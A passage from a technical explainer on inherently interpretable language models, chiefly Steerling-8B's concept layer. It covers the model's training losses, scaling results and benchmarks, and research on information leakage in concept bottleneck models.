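The model uses $n = 33{,}732$ known concepts, taken from Atlas, and $m = 101{,}196$ unknown ones. Each known concept has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the hidden state, and a learned vector $K_i$ with the same dimension as the hidden state. The activation varies from token to token, but the vector is fixed after training. The unknown concepts have activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$ of the same kind, but no labels.

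The output weights are linear, so the logit of a token $y$ splits into the same parts:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{i} k_i \, K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_{j} u_j \, U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y.$$

In an example, a hidden state of (2, 1) and output weights of (1, 1) give a logit of 3. One known concept, "fishing", has an activation of 0.8 and the vector (2, 0), and one unknown concept has an activation of 0.5 and the vector (0, 1.6).

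| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Fishing" | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| Unknown concept | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3.0 |

Setting "fishing" to 0 and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 1.6. The logit is a sum like the moderation filter's, with two extra terms for what the labelled concepts leave out.

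### How much the exact sum proves

The residual is whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the concepts, so the parts add up to the original hidden state no matter what the concepts are. Suppose "fishing" had the meaningless vector (−5, 1) instead. It would appear to lower the logit by 3.2, the residual would grow to (6, −0.6) and contribute 5.4, and the total would still be exactly 3. Madsen and colleagues warn that the decomposition is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual accounts for most of the prediction.

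A researcher can also write an ordinary model's hidden state as an exact sum by decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder and including the reconstruction error as another term. Steerling-8B's advantage must therefore come from its training, which shapes the hidden state around concepts that already had labels.

Steerling-8B splits the transformer's hidden state into concepts and a residual, then recombines them. Until someone edits a concept, the output weights receive the same numbers that the transformer produced. The concept layer is therefore not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, since their classifier passes only the concepts to its last step. An edit works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual afterwards would cancel the edit completely.

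Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the residual out of a smaller model, so that every prediction came entirely from known and unknown concepts. Accuracy on a test of choosing sensible continuations fell from about 36% to 31%, and they kept the residual. So even 135,000 concepts, most of them unlabeled, didn't capture everything the model needed.

To measure how much the concepts do, they add up the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculate the share that doesn't come from the residual. If the known part contributes $a$ to the logit, the unknown part $b$ and the residual $r$, the share is

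$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |r|}.$$

In the example with "fishing" at (2, 0), the share is 2.4/3, or 80%. The finished Steerling-8B averages 89%. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people labelled.

A concept's contribution to a logit can also be a misleading measure of its effect on probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If a concept adds 1.6 to the logit of every token, the probabilities don't change. A large contribution to the chosen token raises its probability only if the concept contributes less to the other tokens.

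### The losses that give each part its role

Training has to make the known concepts match their labels and the unknown ones cover the rest. Madsen and colleagues combine four losses, to which they give equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, is the ordinary error in filling in masked tokens.

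**The concept loss** has to deal with a mismatch. Atlas labels whole chunks of text, but the model computes activations for single tokens. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine the activations of a concept $c$ at the masked tokens $t$ of a chunk:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If the activations were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that the concept occurs at least once. For three masked tokens with activations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, it is

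$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.64.$$

The loss compares this number with the label. It is $-\ln 0.64$, or about 0.45, if Atlas labels the concept as present, and $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02, if not. Training averages these losses over all the known concepts.

One confident token is enough to satisfy the rule, which makes sense when a chunk mentions fishing in a single phrase. But many tiny activations can also satisfy it. A hundred masked tokens with activations of 0.01 give 0.63, almost the same as in the example. The rule trains the model to recognize whether a concept belongs to a chunk, but not where in the chunk it belongs, even though the model's explanations rely on activations at single tokens. Guide Labs later trained on about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens, but only in short phases meant to make the model respond to steering.

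**The reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the known concepts leave out. Let $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ be the known part calculated from the Atlas labels instead of the model's estimates. The target for the unknown part is the remainder, $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$, and the loss is the average squared distance from that target. If both parts match their targets, the residual is zero. This loss does not require any unknown concept to stand for an idea that a person would recognise.

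**The independence loss** discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already hold. For every pair of entries, one from the known part and one from the unknown part, it measures the covariance, which is how far the two rise and fall together across the masked tokens. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)} \lVert \Psi^{\top}\Phi \rVert_F^2,$$

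where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the known and unknown parts with their averages subtracted, $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of masked tokens. The double bars with the subscript $F$, when squared, mean the sum of the squares of all the entries.

Covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $x$ and $x^2$ have a covariance of zero, even though $x$ completely determines $x^2$. Madsen and colleagues chose this measure because the model adds its parts together and the output weights are linear, so linear overlap is the kind that would distort the contributions. The choice is reasonable for calculating attributions, but low covariance doesn't show that the unknown concepts contain no information about the known ones.

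The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the network for unknown concepts, so they can't change the known ones. Dropout further constrains the residual by randomly removing some of it during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in a later stage. In that later stage, the researchers also added a term to keep the residual independent of the known concepts.

### Teacher forcing and the limit on concepts

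Early in training, the concept estimates are unreliable. If the output depends on them, training the model to predict tokens can also cause leakage, where the estimates encode information beyond the concepts themselves. Koh and colleagues' independent training avoids leakage, but it doesn't train the model to use its own estimates.

Madsen and colleagues compromise by using teacher forcing. With a certain probability, they replace the estimated known part with the one calculated from the Atlas labels. This probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 by the middle of the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens. It then falls to 0 during mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens, so that the model ends up relying only on its own estimates. They treat the unknown part similarly, but because it has no labels, they use the remainder $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ instead.

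A poor schedule can weaken the link between concepts and their names without reducing the model's language ability. In a smaller trial model, the researchers let the probability fall to 0 early on, and language ability didn't suffer. But the tokens that each concept promotes fit the concept's name less well. Another language model rated this fit from 1 to 5, and the average was about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5.

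During mid-training, Guide Labs also limited the concepts that can contribute at each token to the 32 known and 128 unknown ones with the highest activations. This cuts a possible 134,928 contributions to 160, plus the residual. A 200-token answer could still involve 32,000 contributions, which is a lot to read, so Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over a chunk and ranks the totals. The ranking is much easier to use, but a concept that adds 2 to one token's logit and subtracts 2 from another's has a total of zero and disappears from the ranking.

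### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues set out conditions for inherent interpretability, each of which corresponds to a part of this design. They group nativeness, agreement and validity as "causal faithfulness", which concerns the variable and its effects. They group interpretation and coverage as "semantic faithfulness", which concerns what a person learns from the explanation.

| Condition | What it requires | What serves it in Steerling-8B |
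|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variables take part in computing the output | The concept layer, placed before the output weights |
| Agreement | The stated contributions predict the effect of an edit, within a set tolerance | The plain sum and the linear output weights |
| Validity | Edits stay within the kinds of states that training covered | Training on masked text |
| Interpretation | Each description is accurate about what its variable encodes | The Atlas labels and the concept loss |
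| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | The reconstruction loss and the pressure on the residual |

The design satisfies some of these much more firmly than others. Agreement is exact when someone edits an activation in the concept layer and looks at the logits in that same step. This agreement doesn't extend to the whole answer, because each token the model fills in changes the context for the rest. Guide Labs' steering method also adds a concept's vector to earlier layers of the transformer, and later layers then transform it in ways the sum doesn't describe.

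The concepts are native to the model's computation in the sense that editing a concept variable changes the output. This nativeness is weaker than in a strict bottleneck, because the concept layer passes the hidden state on unchanged unless a variable is edited.

Edits to the input are the most clearly valid. To find out how much a word in the prompt mattered, researchers can replace it with the mask token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. An ordinary language model may never have been trained on a blank or random replacement. However, training on masked text doesn't prepare a model for edits to its concepts. Steerling-8B responded poorly to steering at the end of its main training run. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of such edits in training, so they added the special phases.

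Coverage depends on a threshold that developers choose, so "inherently interpretable" can mean quite different things for different models. Establishing interpretation requires evidence about what each variable represents, which no formula can provide. A variable can meet the conditions of nativeness, agreement and validity even if its label is wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would still correctly predict the effect of an edit, but the label would not show that the edit also changed the gender information.

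### What stays opaque

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the transformer and holds about 4% of the model's parameters. It shows which concepts raised a token's score, but not why those concepts were active.

Suppose a model like this correctly completes "17 × 24 =" with "408", and the largest contributions come from the concepts "arithmetic" and "multiplication". These concepts would presumably make many other numbers more likely too, so they can't explain why the model produced 408. The multiplication took place earlier, in the transformer, and its result may well have reached the output through unknown concepts or the residual. A correct list of concepts can also leave out the step somebody needs to check when an answer depends on a chain of reasoning, a plan or a guess about what the user wants.

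Researchers can trace a concept part of the way back to the input. To estimate how much a single amino acid affects a concept, Ismail and colleagues take the difference between the amino acid's embedding and the mask token's, and multiply it by the concept's sensitivity to small changes in the embedding. Steerling-8B comes with a related method that scores each word of the prompt by its effect on an output token. The model can also retrieve the training passages that most resemble an output, though Madsen and colleagues stress that resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the output. These tools help explain where a computation starts and the concept layer describes how it ends, but the steps in between are no easier to follow than in other transformers.

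Madsen and colleagues accept this limit, and call inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries".

### Other built-in designs

Some other designs impose structure in different places or with fewer labels. Gao and colleagues sort the full range of designs into five families, one of which is concept bottlenecks.

Backpack language models give each word in the vocabulary several learned "sense vectors", which don't depend on context. A transformer assigns each sense $v_i$ a non-negative weight $\alpha_i$ based on the current context, and the model computes its output from the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Each sense always pushes the output in the same direction, so what people learn from studying it once applies in every context. But nobody names the senses in advance, and the transformer that sets the weights is as hard to interpret as the one in Steerling-8B.

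Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, label examples of only a few important concepts. They assign each concept a fixed direction before training, then pull its labelled examples towards that direction while the rest of the representation organises itself. They tested the method on small networks that compress and reconstruct colours, placing "red" on the first axis with about 83 labels among 96,064 training samples. Removing that axis from the hidden state spoiled the reconstruction of red but left the other colours they report, such as lime and purple, intact.

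Deleting the concept permanently was harder. When Fraser and Wielopolski set the axis's weights to zero, the network lost cyan as well as red, because other colours had come to depend on that axis. They fixed this by pushing all samples away from the axis during training, so that only red remained on it. This method is attractive for safety, where developers may care most about a handful of dangerous concepts. However, the networks had just four or five hidden dimensions, and colours have a much simpler structure than language.

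Neither design makes the inside of the transformer interpretable. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) go further by placing a bottleneck in every layer, before the block that processes each position separately. Each of these blocks receives only a few active features from a very large dictionary. Storing such a dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number when needed. Each coordinate of the direction depends on certain binary digits of that number, and is positive if those digits contain an even number of 1s and negative otherwise. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and last digits is positive, and one that depends only on the first is negative. With a suitable choice of digits, any two directions are almost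 at right angles, which limits interference between features.

Unlike Steerling-8B or a sparse autoencoder, this design makes the model compute through its features at every stage. But the features have no names, so researchers have to interpret them after training, much as they do with a sparse autoencoder. Mack and colleagues found that a feature's positive and negative values usually stood for unrelated things. They also estimate that their larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary transformer of similar ability.

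Developers of weight-sparse transformers force most of the weights to zero, so that each component connects to only a few others and researchers can trace small circuits from input to output. This addresses the part of the computation that a concept layer does not explain, but it takes even more compute than a concept layer does. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the usual training compute. Researchers also still have to work out what each circuit does.

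## What the constraint costs as models grow

Researchers have long worried that interpretability reduces capability, because a network that must compute through human concepts has fewer ways to solve a task than one without that restriction. Koh and colleagues found such a loss in identifying birds but not in grading knee X-rays. Madsen and colleagues claim that in language models the loss from a concept layer is small and doesn't grow with model size, and that larger models become easier to interpret.

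Whether a concept layer's compute overhead grows matters as much as how large it is. Many developers might accept a layer that always required 10% more compute, but they would soon give it up if that overhead doubled with each generation of models.

### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary models that generate one token after another, diffusion models like Steerling-8B, and a version of each with a concept layer. The transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters. All runs used the same source of text and optimiser.

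Each family had four compute budgets, and for each budget the researchers trained four to six sizes of model. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to make do with less text. By their formula, $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations are enough to train an ordinary model of 400 million parameters on about 29 billion tokens, or one of 1.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion. They then fitted curves in three steps:

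1. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of model size. Its lowest point gives the best size for that budget and the loss $L^*$ at that size.
2. They fitted a power law, $L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$, to the four lowest points, where $C$ is the compute. The more negative the exponent, the faster the loss falls.
3. They fitted a joint formula to all the runs,

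$$L(P,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct token, measured in nats. For diffusion models, it is an estimate of an upper bound on this value, so each kind of model can be compared only with its own concept versions, not with the other kind.

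| Family | Exponent $\alpha_L$ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 |
| Ordinary with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues don't believe that concept models improve faster than ordinary ones and eventually overtake them, as the steeper slopes would imply. They plausibly attribute those slopes to the library of about 135,000 known and unknown concepts that every concept model in the study carries, however small. The concept layer accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 5% in the largest. The library therefore handicaps the small models most, which raises the left end of the curve and makes the curve look steeper.

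They summarise the result as a "small, fixed" offset in the exponents, but a fixed offset in an exponent means that the gap between the two curves changes with compute. The gap shrinks here, at least partly because the small models' handicap fades with scale. Nobody knows what slope would remain without that effect, and it could be slightly shallower than the ordinary one. The study is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow rapidly within the range it covers, but much weaker evidence that the penalty stays constant beyond it.

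The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list for the concept families run from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 31. The budgets for the ordinary families span a factor of 17. Both ranges are narrower than the three orders of magnitude they describe the sweep as covering. Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

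Steerling-8B tests the extrapolation. The joint formula, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the finished model reached 2.72. This 0.11-nat difference means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 10% lower than predicted. Extending the power law gave a much worse prediction of 2.25. The joint formula's result is respectable, especially since the large run used a different mixture of text and a different masking schedule. But the forecast was itself for concept models, so the result doesn't show how the concept layer affects loss at this size. Measuring that would require an 8B diffusion model without the layer, trained on the same data, which the study doesn't have. Its direct comparisons of models with and without the layer stop at around $10^{20}$ operations, less than 1% of Steerling-8B's compute.

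The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect its share to be less than 1% in frontier models. The share will keep falling only if the concept library stays the same size, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. In the current design, each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million known concepts would add about 8 billion parameters and double the size of Steerling-8B. Unknown concepts need far fewer parameters each because they share a compressed table.

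Labelling the training text also takes compute, which the training figures leave out, but the amount seems modest. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, running the 0.6-billion-parameter annotator over 1.2 trillion tokens takes about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 2% of the compute for Steerling-8B.

### Against other models of its size

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which they say were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on tests of common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics. Each average covers seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions.

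| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as "within approximately 10%" of the others' average, but that average includes two older models that it beats. It trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. After instruction tuning, it is 26% below the others' average. LLaDA is perhaps the fairest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model and Guide Labs based its tuning recipe on LLaDA's. The Guide Labs model trails LLaDA by 10 points before instruction tuning and by 21 after.

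The concept layer may have little to do with this. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and Madsen and colleagues report problems with its training. Late in the main run, the schedule masked so much of the text that the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The data also contained too little mathematics and code. Mid-training on 150 billion better-chosen tokens then raised the average score by 10 points. With so many differences, the benchmark comparison can't show how much the concept layer lowers scores, if at all. It does show that a model with a concept layer can match open models from 2023.

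### Does a larger model become easier to interpret?

The more surprising claim is that interpretability improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues measure interpretability in four ways. Two are training losses, the concept loss and the independence loss between the known and unknown parts of the hidden state. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a logit that doesn't come from the residual. The fourth, label match, is a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well a concept's tokens fit its name.

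All four measures improved with compute in both families. Larger models mainly improved the two losses, while more training text mainly improved the label match, so no single split of a compute budget between model size and text is best for all four. The table compares the Steerling-8B base model with two forecasts from the small models, one based on compute alone and the other on model size and amount of text.

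| Measure | Better if | Steerling-8B | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Label match | higher | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

Steerling-8B's **concept loss** is only 0.002, mostly because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every passage. Suppose a passage contains 12 of the 33,732 known concepts. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 12 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.003. The loss alone is therefore a poor measure of how well Steerling-8B recognises the concepts that are present. Better measures would be the share of those concepts it finds and the share of its detections that are wrong.

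Independence loss was better than the forecast from compute, which Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but two and a half times the forecast from model size and training text, which fits the small models more closely. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86. The loss is also hard to interpret because it depends on how large the entries in both parts are. Halving every entry would cut the loss to a sixteenth without making the parts any less related.

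**Concept contribution** can mislead when the parts have opposite signs. Suppose the known concepts contribute +3 to a logit, the unknown concepts −2 and the residual +0.5. The measure is

$$\frac{3 + 2}{3 + 2 + 0.5} = 0.91,$$

which suggests that the residual hardly matters. But the logit is only 1.5, and the residual supplies a third of it.

Counting known and unknown concepts together can also hide how little the known ones contribute. If the known concepts contributed 0.5, the unknown ones 4.5 and the residual 0.5, the combined share would again be 0.91, although the known concepts, which have human labels, would supply only 9% of the total. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined share, both in their scaling results and for each stage of training.

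The researchers tested two versions of the unknown part in a smaller model, one with a full table of concept vectors and one with a compressed table. The concept contribution was about 0.90 with the full table and 0.80 with the compressed one. The label match was the same for both, so the extra capacity for unlabelled concepts raised the score without making the labelled ones any clearer.

The **label match** score of 3.77 is decent but not excellent, since a 3 on the judge's scale means that the tokens partly represent the concept and a 4 means that they mostly do. The judge, Mistral Small, also named the concepts. It rates only the tokens that a concept makes more likely, so a good rating doesn't show that the concept becomes active in the right passages. For diffusion models, the forecast based on compute levels off at 3.92, which would leave little room for improvement, but the uncertainty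 range extends to 5.

The improvement with scale seems real on these measures, within the range tested. Part of it may again come from the fixed library, since a hidden state of 320 numbers, as in the smallest models, has little room for tens of thousands of distinct concepts. The trend also compares finished models of different sizes. During Steerling-8B's main training run, concept loss and independence loss both got worse in the later stages.

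### What other designs pay

Sun and colleagues found that the constraint barely affected classification. On four datasets, their concept classifier scored within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary one, and slightly higher on two. For generation, they used the original Llama 3 8B to measure the perplexity of each generator's text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

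| Training text | Ordinary generator | Concept generator |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues call these results similar, arguing that text that isn't fluent quickly reaches a perplexity of about 500. That is fair as far as grammar goes, but perplexity nearly doubled for Yelp reviews and rose by almost half for news, with at most four concepts in each case. Most of this increase came from the concept design, not from the adversarial training that makes the concepts controllable. For film reviews, the increase came from the adversarial training. Without it, the concept generator had a perplexity of 59.2, which was better than the ordinary generator's.

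For proteins, Ismail and colleagues conclude that interpretability "does not compromise performance". They tested their models on 10,000 antibodies, where random guessing would give a perplexity of 33. At 24 million parameters, the concept model had a perplexity of 4.3, against 8.2 for an ordinary model built to a similar recipe. At 150 million, the ordinary model was slightly better, at 3.0 against 3.2. The two largest concept models, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, both scored about 2.5 and beat ESM2, a well-known family of protein models, but differences in training could explain their advantage. These results show no sign that the constraint makes predictions much worse, but only the two smaller sizes allow a reasonably close comparison, and the concept model did better at only one of them. Ismail and colleagues also found that larger models were no easier to control through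 their concepts, even where their predictions improved.

Mack and colleagues report a much larger overhead for parity bottleneck layers, which force the input to part of every transformer layer through a few active features. Their smaller model, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary transformer to reach about the same loss, and each token took about 1.5 times as long to process. Their larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as much text and 1.2 times as long per token. Multiplied together, these figures mean that training took about 14 times as long for the smaller model and 8 times as long for the larger, which are the two ends of their overall estimate. The overhead falls with size here too, but two sizes are hardly enough to establish a trend.

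The difference in performance loss makes sense given how each design restricts information. In Mack and colleagues' transformer, information that doesn't fit into the active features can't reach that part of the layer. In Steerling-8B, the residual lets the whole hidden state through. A small performance loss is therefore much less surprising for Steerling-8B than it would be for a strict bottleneck, and it doesn't show that a language model can work well through named concepts alone.

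### The distance to the frontier

The models in the benchmark table date from 2023 to early 2025, and all are far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Steerling-8B's base model solves 44% of a standard set of grade-school word problems and 8.5% of a set of short programming exercises. Leading models have had almost perfect scores on both tests for some time.

Nobody has reported a frontier model with a concept layer. Madsen and colleagues think their scaling curves suggest that one is feasible. This is plausible, but it requires extrapolating far beyond their data. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 1,300 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and over 300,000 times as much as the largest budget used to fit the curves.

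Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Steerling-8B's training stopped at instruction tuning, where the model learns from example answers. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future rewards could depend on which concepts a model uses, but haven't tried this. Their curves describe pretraining, so they can't show how a concept layer would affect a model's gains from reinforcement learning, or whether the concepts would stay readable afterwards.

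## Whether a concept variable means only what its label says

A moderation filter might have only one concept variable, "medical context", and receive posts so vague that the best estimate for each is 0.5. Training rewards the filter both for estimating the concept well and for removing the right posts. It could do both by encoding the removal decision in the variable, giving 0.51 to every post that should come down and 0.49 to every post that should stay. A moderator would read either score as a nearly even chance of a medical context. But the last step can multiply the variable by 400 and subtract 200, which gives logits of 4 and −4, or removal probabilities of 98% and 2%.

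The concept loss barely penalizes this trick. If half the posts are medical, and whether a post is medical is unrelated to whether it should be removed, the trick raises the average concept loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. But it ruins interventions. If a moderator learns that a post is medical and sets the variable to 1, the logit rises to 200 and the filter removes the post regardless of its content.

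This is an extreme case of leakage: the variable carries far more than its label describes.

### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained each model with just one of the ten clinical concepts and compared it with a predictor that received that concept's true value. If a variable contained only information about its concept, the model should do no better than this predictor.

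| Source of the concept values | Knee grade error, one concept | Knee grade error, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models predicted the grade far more accurately than the true concept values allow. The best had an error of 0.44 with a single concept, about the same as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network. It must have extracted much of the information about the grade from the X-ray and passed it through a variable named after one clinical sign.

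Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that only independent training may work as intended. They considered the results of sequential training similar to those from the true concept values in this test. But sequential training had a lower error than the true values for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other, which suggests that it also let some extra information through.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, the kind of highlighting that Adebayo tested, to see which parts of an image influence a variable. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour", even with independent training. One likely reason is that all birds of a species have the same labels in this dataset, so a model that recognises the species can infer its leg colour without using the legs in the image. However, saliency maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu's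 team says existing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor using only those values could do no better than chance. They first trained the concept network without odd/even labels, then trained a second network to do the task from the probabilities the first one produced. The second network was right 69% of the time.

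This works because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, 4s and everything else. Two images that clearly don't show a 4 can still lie at different distances from that boundary, and the second network learns which distances go with odd numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured much of the data this way, and that using more of these concepts captured more of the data.

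Several obvious remedies did not fully work:

- **Rounding each concept to yes or no** reduces leakage, but a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts still captured more about the digits than one might expect. (Rounding wouldn't help the moderation filter at all, because 0.51 rounds to 1 and 0.49 to 0.)
- **Adding an unlabelled variable** is meant to give the extra information somewhere else to go. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the task was to tell whether at least two of them were "yes". They labelled two of the properties and left a spare variable for the third. The spare variable did not reliably learn the third property, and sometimes it picked up information about the other two.
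- **Removing correlations between the variables** left enough information for the researchers to predict any of three digit concepts from any of the variables.

The last two remedies resemble Steerling-8B's unknown concepts and its independence loss. Mahinpei and colleagues' models were tiny, so the results may not carry over to larger ones, but the results show that these design choices alone can't establish what a variable contains.

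### Measuring what leaks

Information theory gives leakage a precise meaning. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. It is one bit if $B$ is a fair coin toss and $A$ reveals the result, and zero if $A$ and $B$ are independent.

Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the variable that is meant to represent it, and $Y$ the correct answer to the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage, citing earlier work that includes Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*:

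$$\text{between concepts: } I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad \text{about the task: } I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a perfect "black wings" variable would contain some information about tails. Only information beyond that amount counts as leakage between concepts. In the moderation filter, the true concept contains no information about the answer. If half the posts should come down, the variable contains one bit of information about the answer, and that whole bit is leakage about the task.

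Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure how much all the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ reveal about the answer $y$ to someone who already knows the true concepts $c$:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $y$. It is estimated by training one classifier to predict $y$ from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The leakage is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses.

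Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data, where they could control how much extra information the predicted concepts contained. In nearly all of their set-ups, the estimates fell as they reduced that information. But the results depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests, another tree-based method, often gave negative values, which are impossible for the true quantity. In a preliminary test, they also trained concept bottleneck models jointly on artificial data, and leakage fell as they increased $\lambda$, the weight on concept errors.

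If the second classifier misses a pattern, the estimate will be too low, so a low estimate in a safety check may mean only that the classifier was too weak. The measure also covers only information about one particular answer, which for a language model would presumably be the next token. A variable could reveal a writer's gender while hardly affecting the average prediction.

### Containing a concept and containing nothing else

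*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a variable for being *sufficient*, meaning that the concept can be recovered from it, but does not require it to be *minimal*, meaning that it contains nothing else. In principle, a variable could encode the whole input and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

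Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a third term to the task and concept losses. In symbols, training also tries to reduce $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, which is the information that the variable $Z_j$ contains about the input $X$ once the concept $C_j$ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, this works as follows:

1. Each variable gets a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.
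2. Training penalises the squared distance between the variable and its target. A number $\gamma$ sets how much this counts.
3. Training also adds random noise to the variable, with a standard deviation of 1.

The noise would hide a signal as small as the difference between 0.51 and 0.49, and the penalty would apply to any signal large enough to detect despite the noise.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues held back some attributes in each dataset and measured how much the concept variables revealed about them. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about these attributes that the variables removed, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The "minimal" columns show the model with the highest $\gamma$.

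| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Rendered 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
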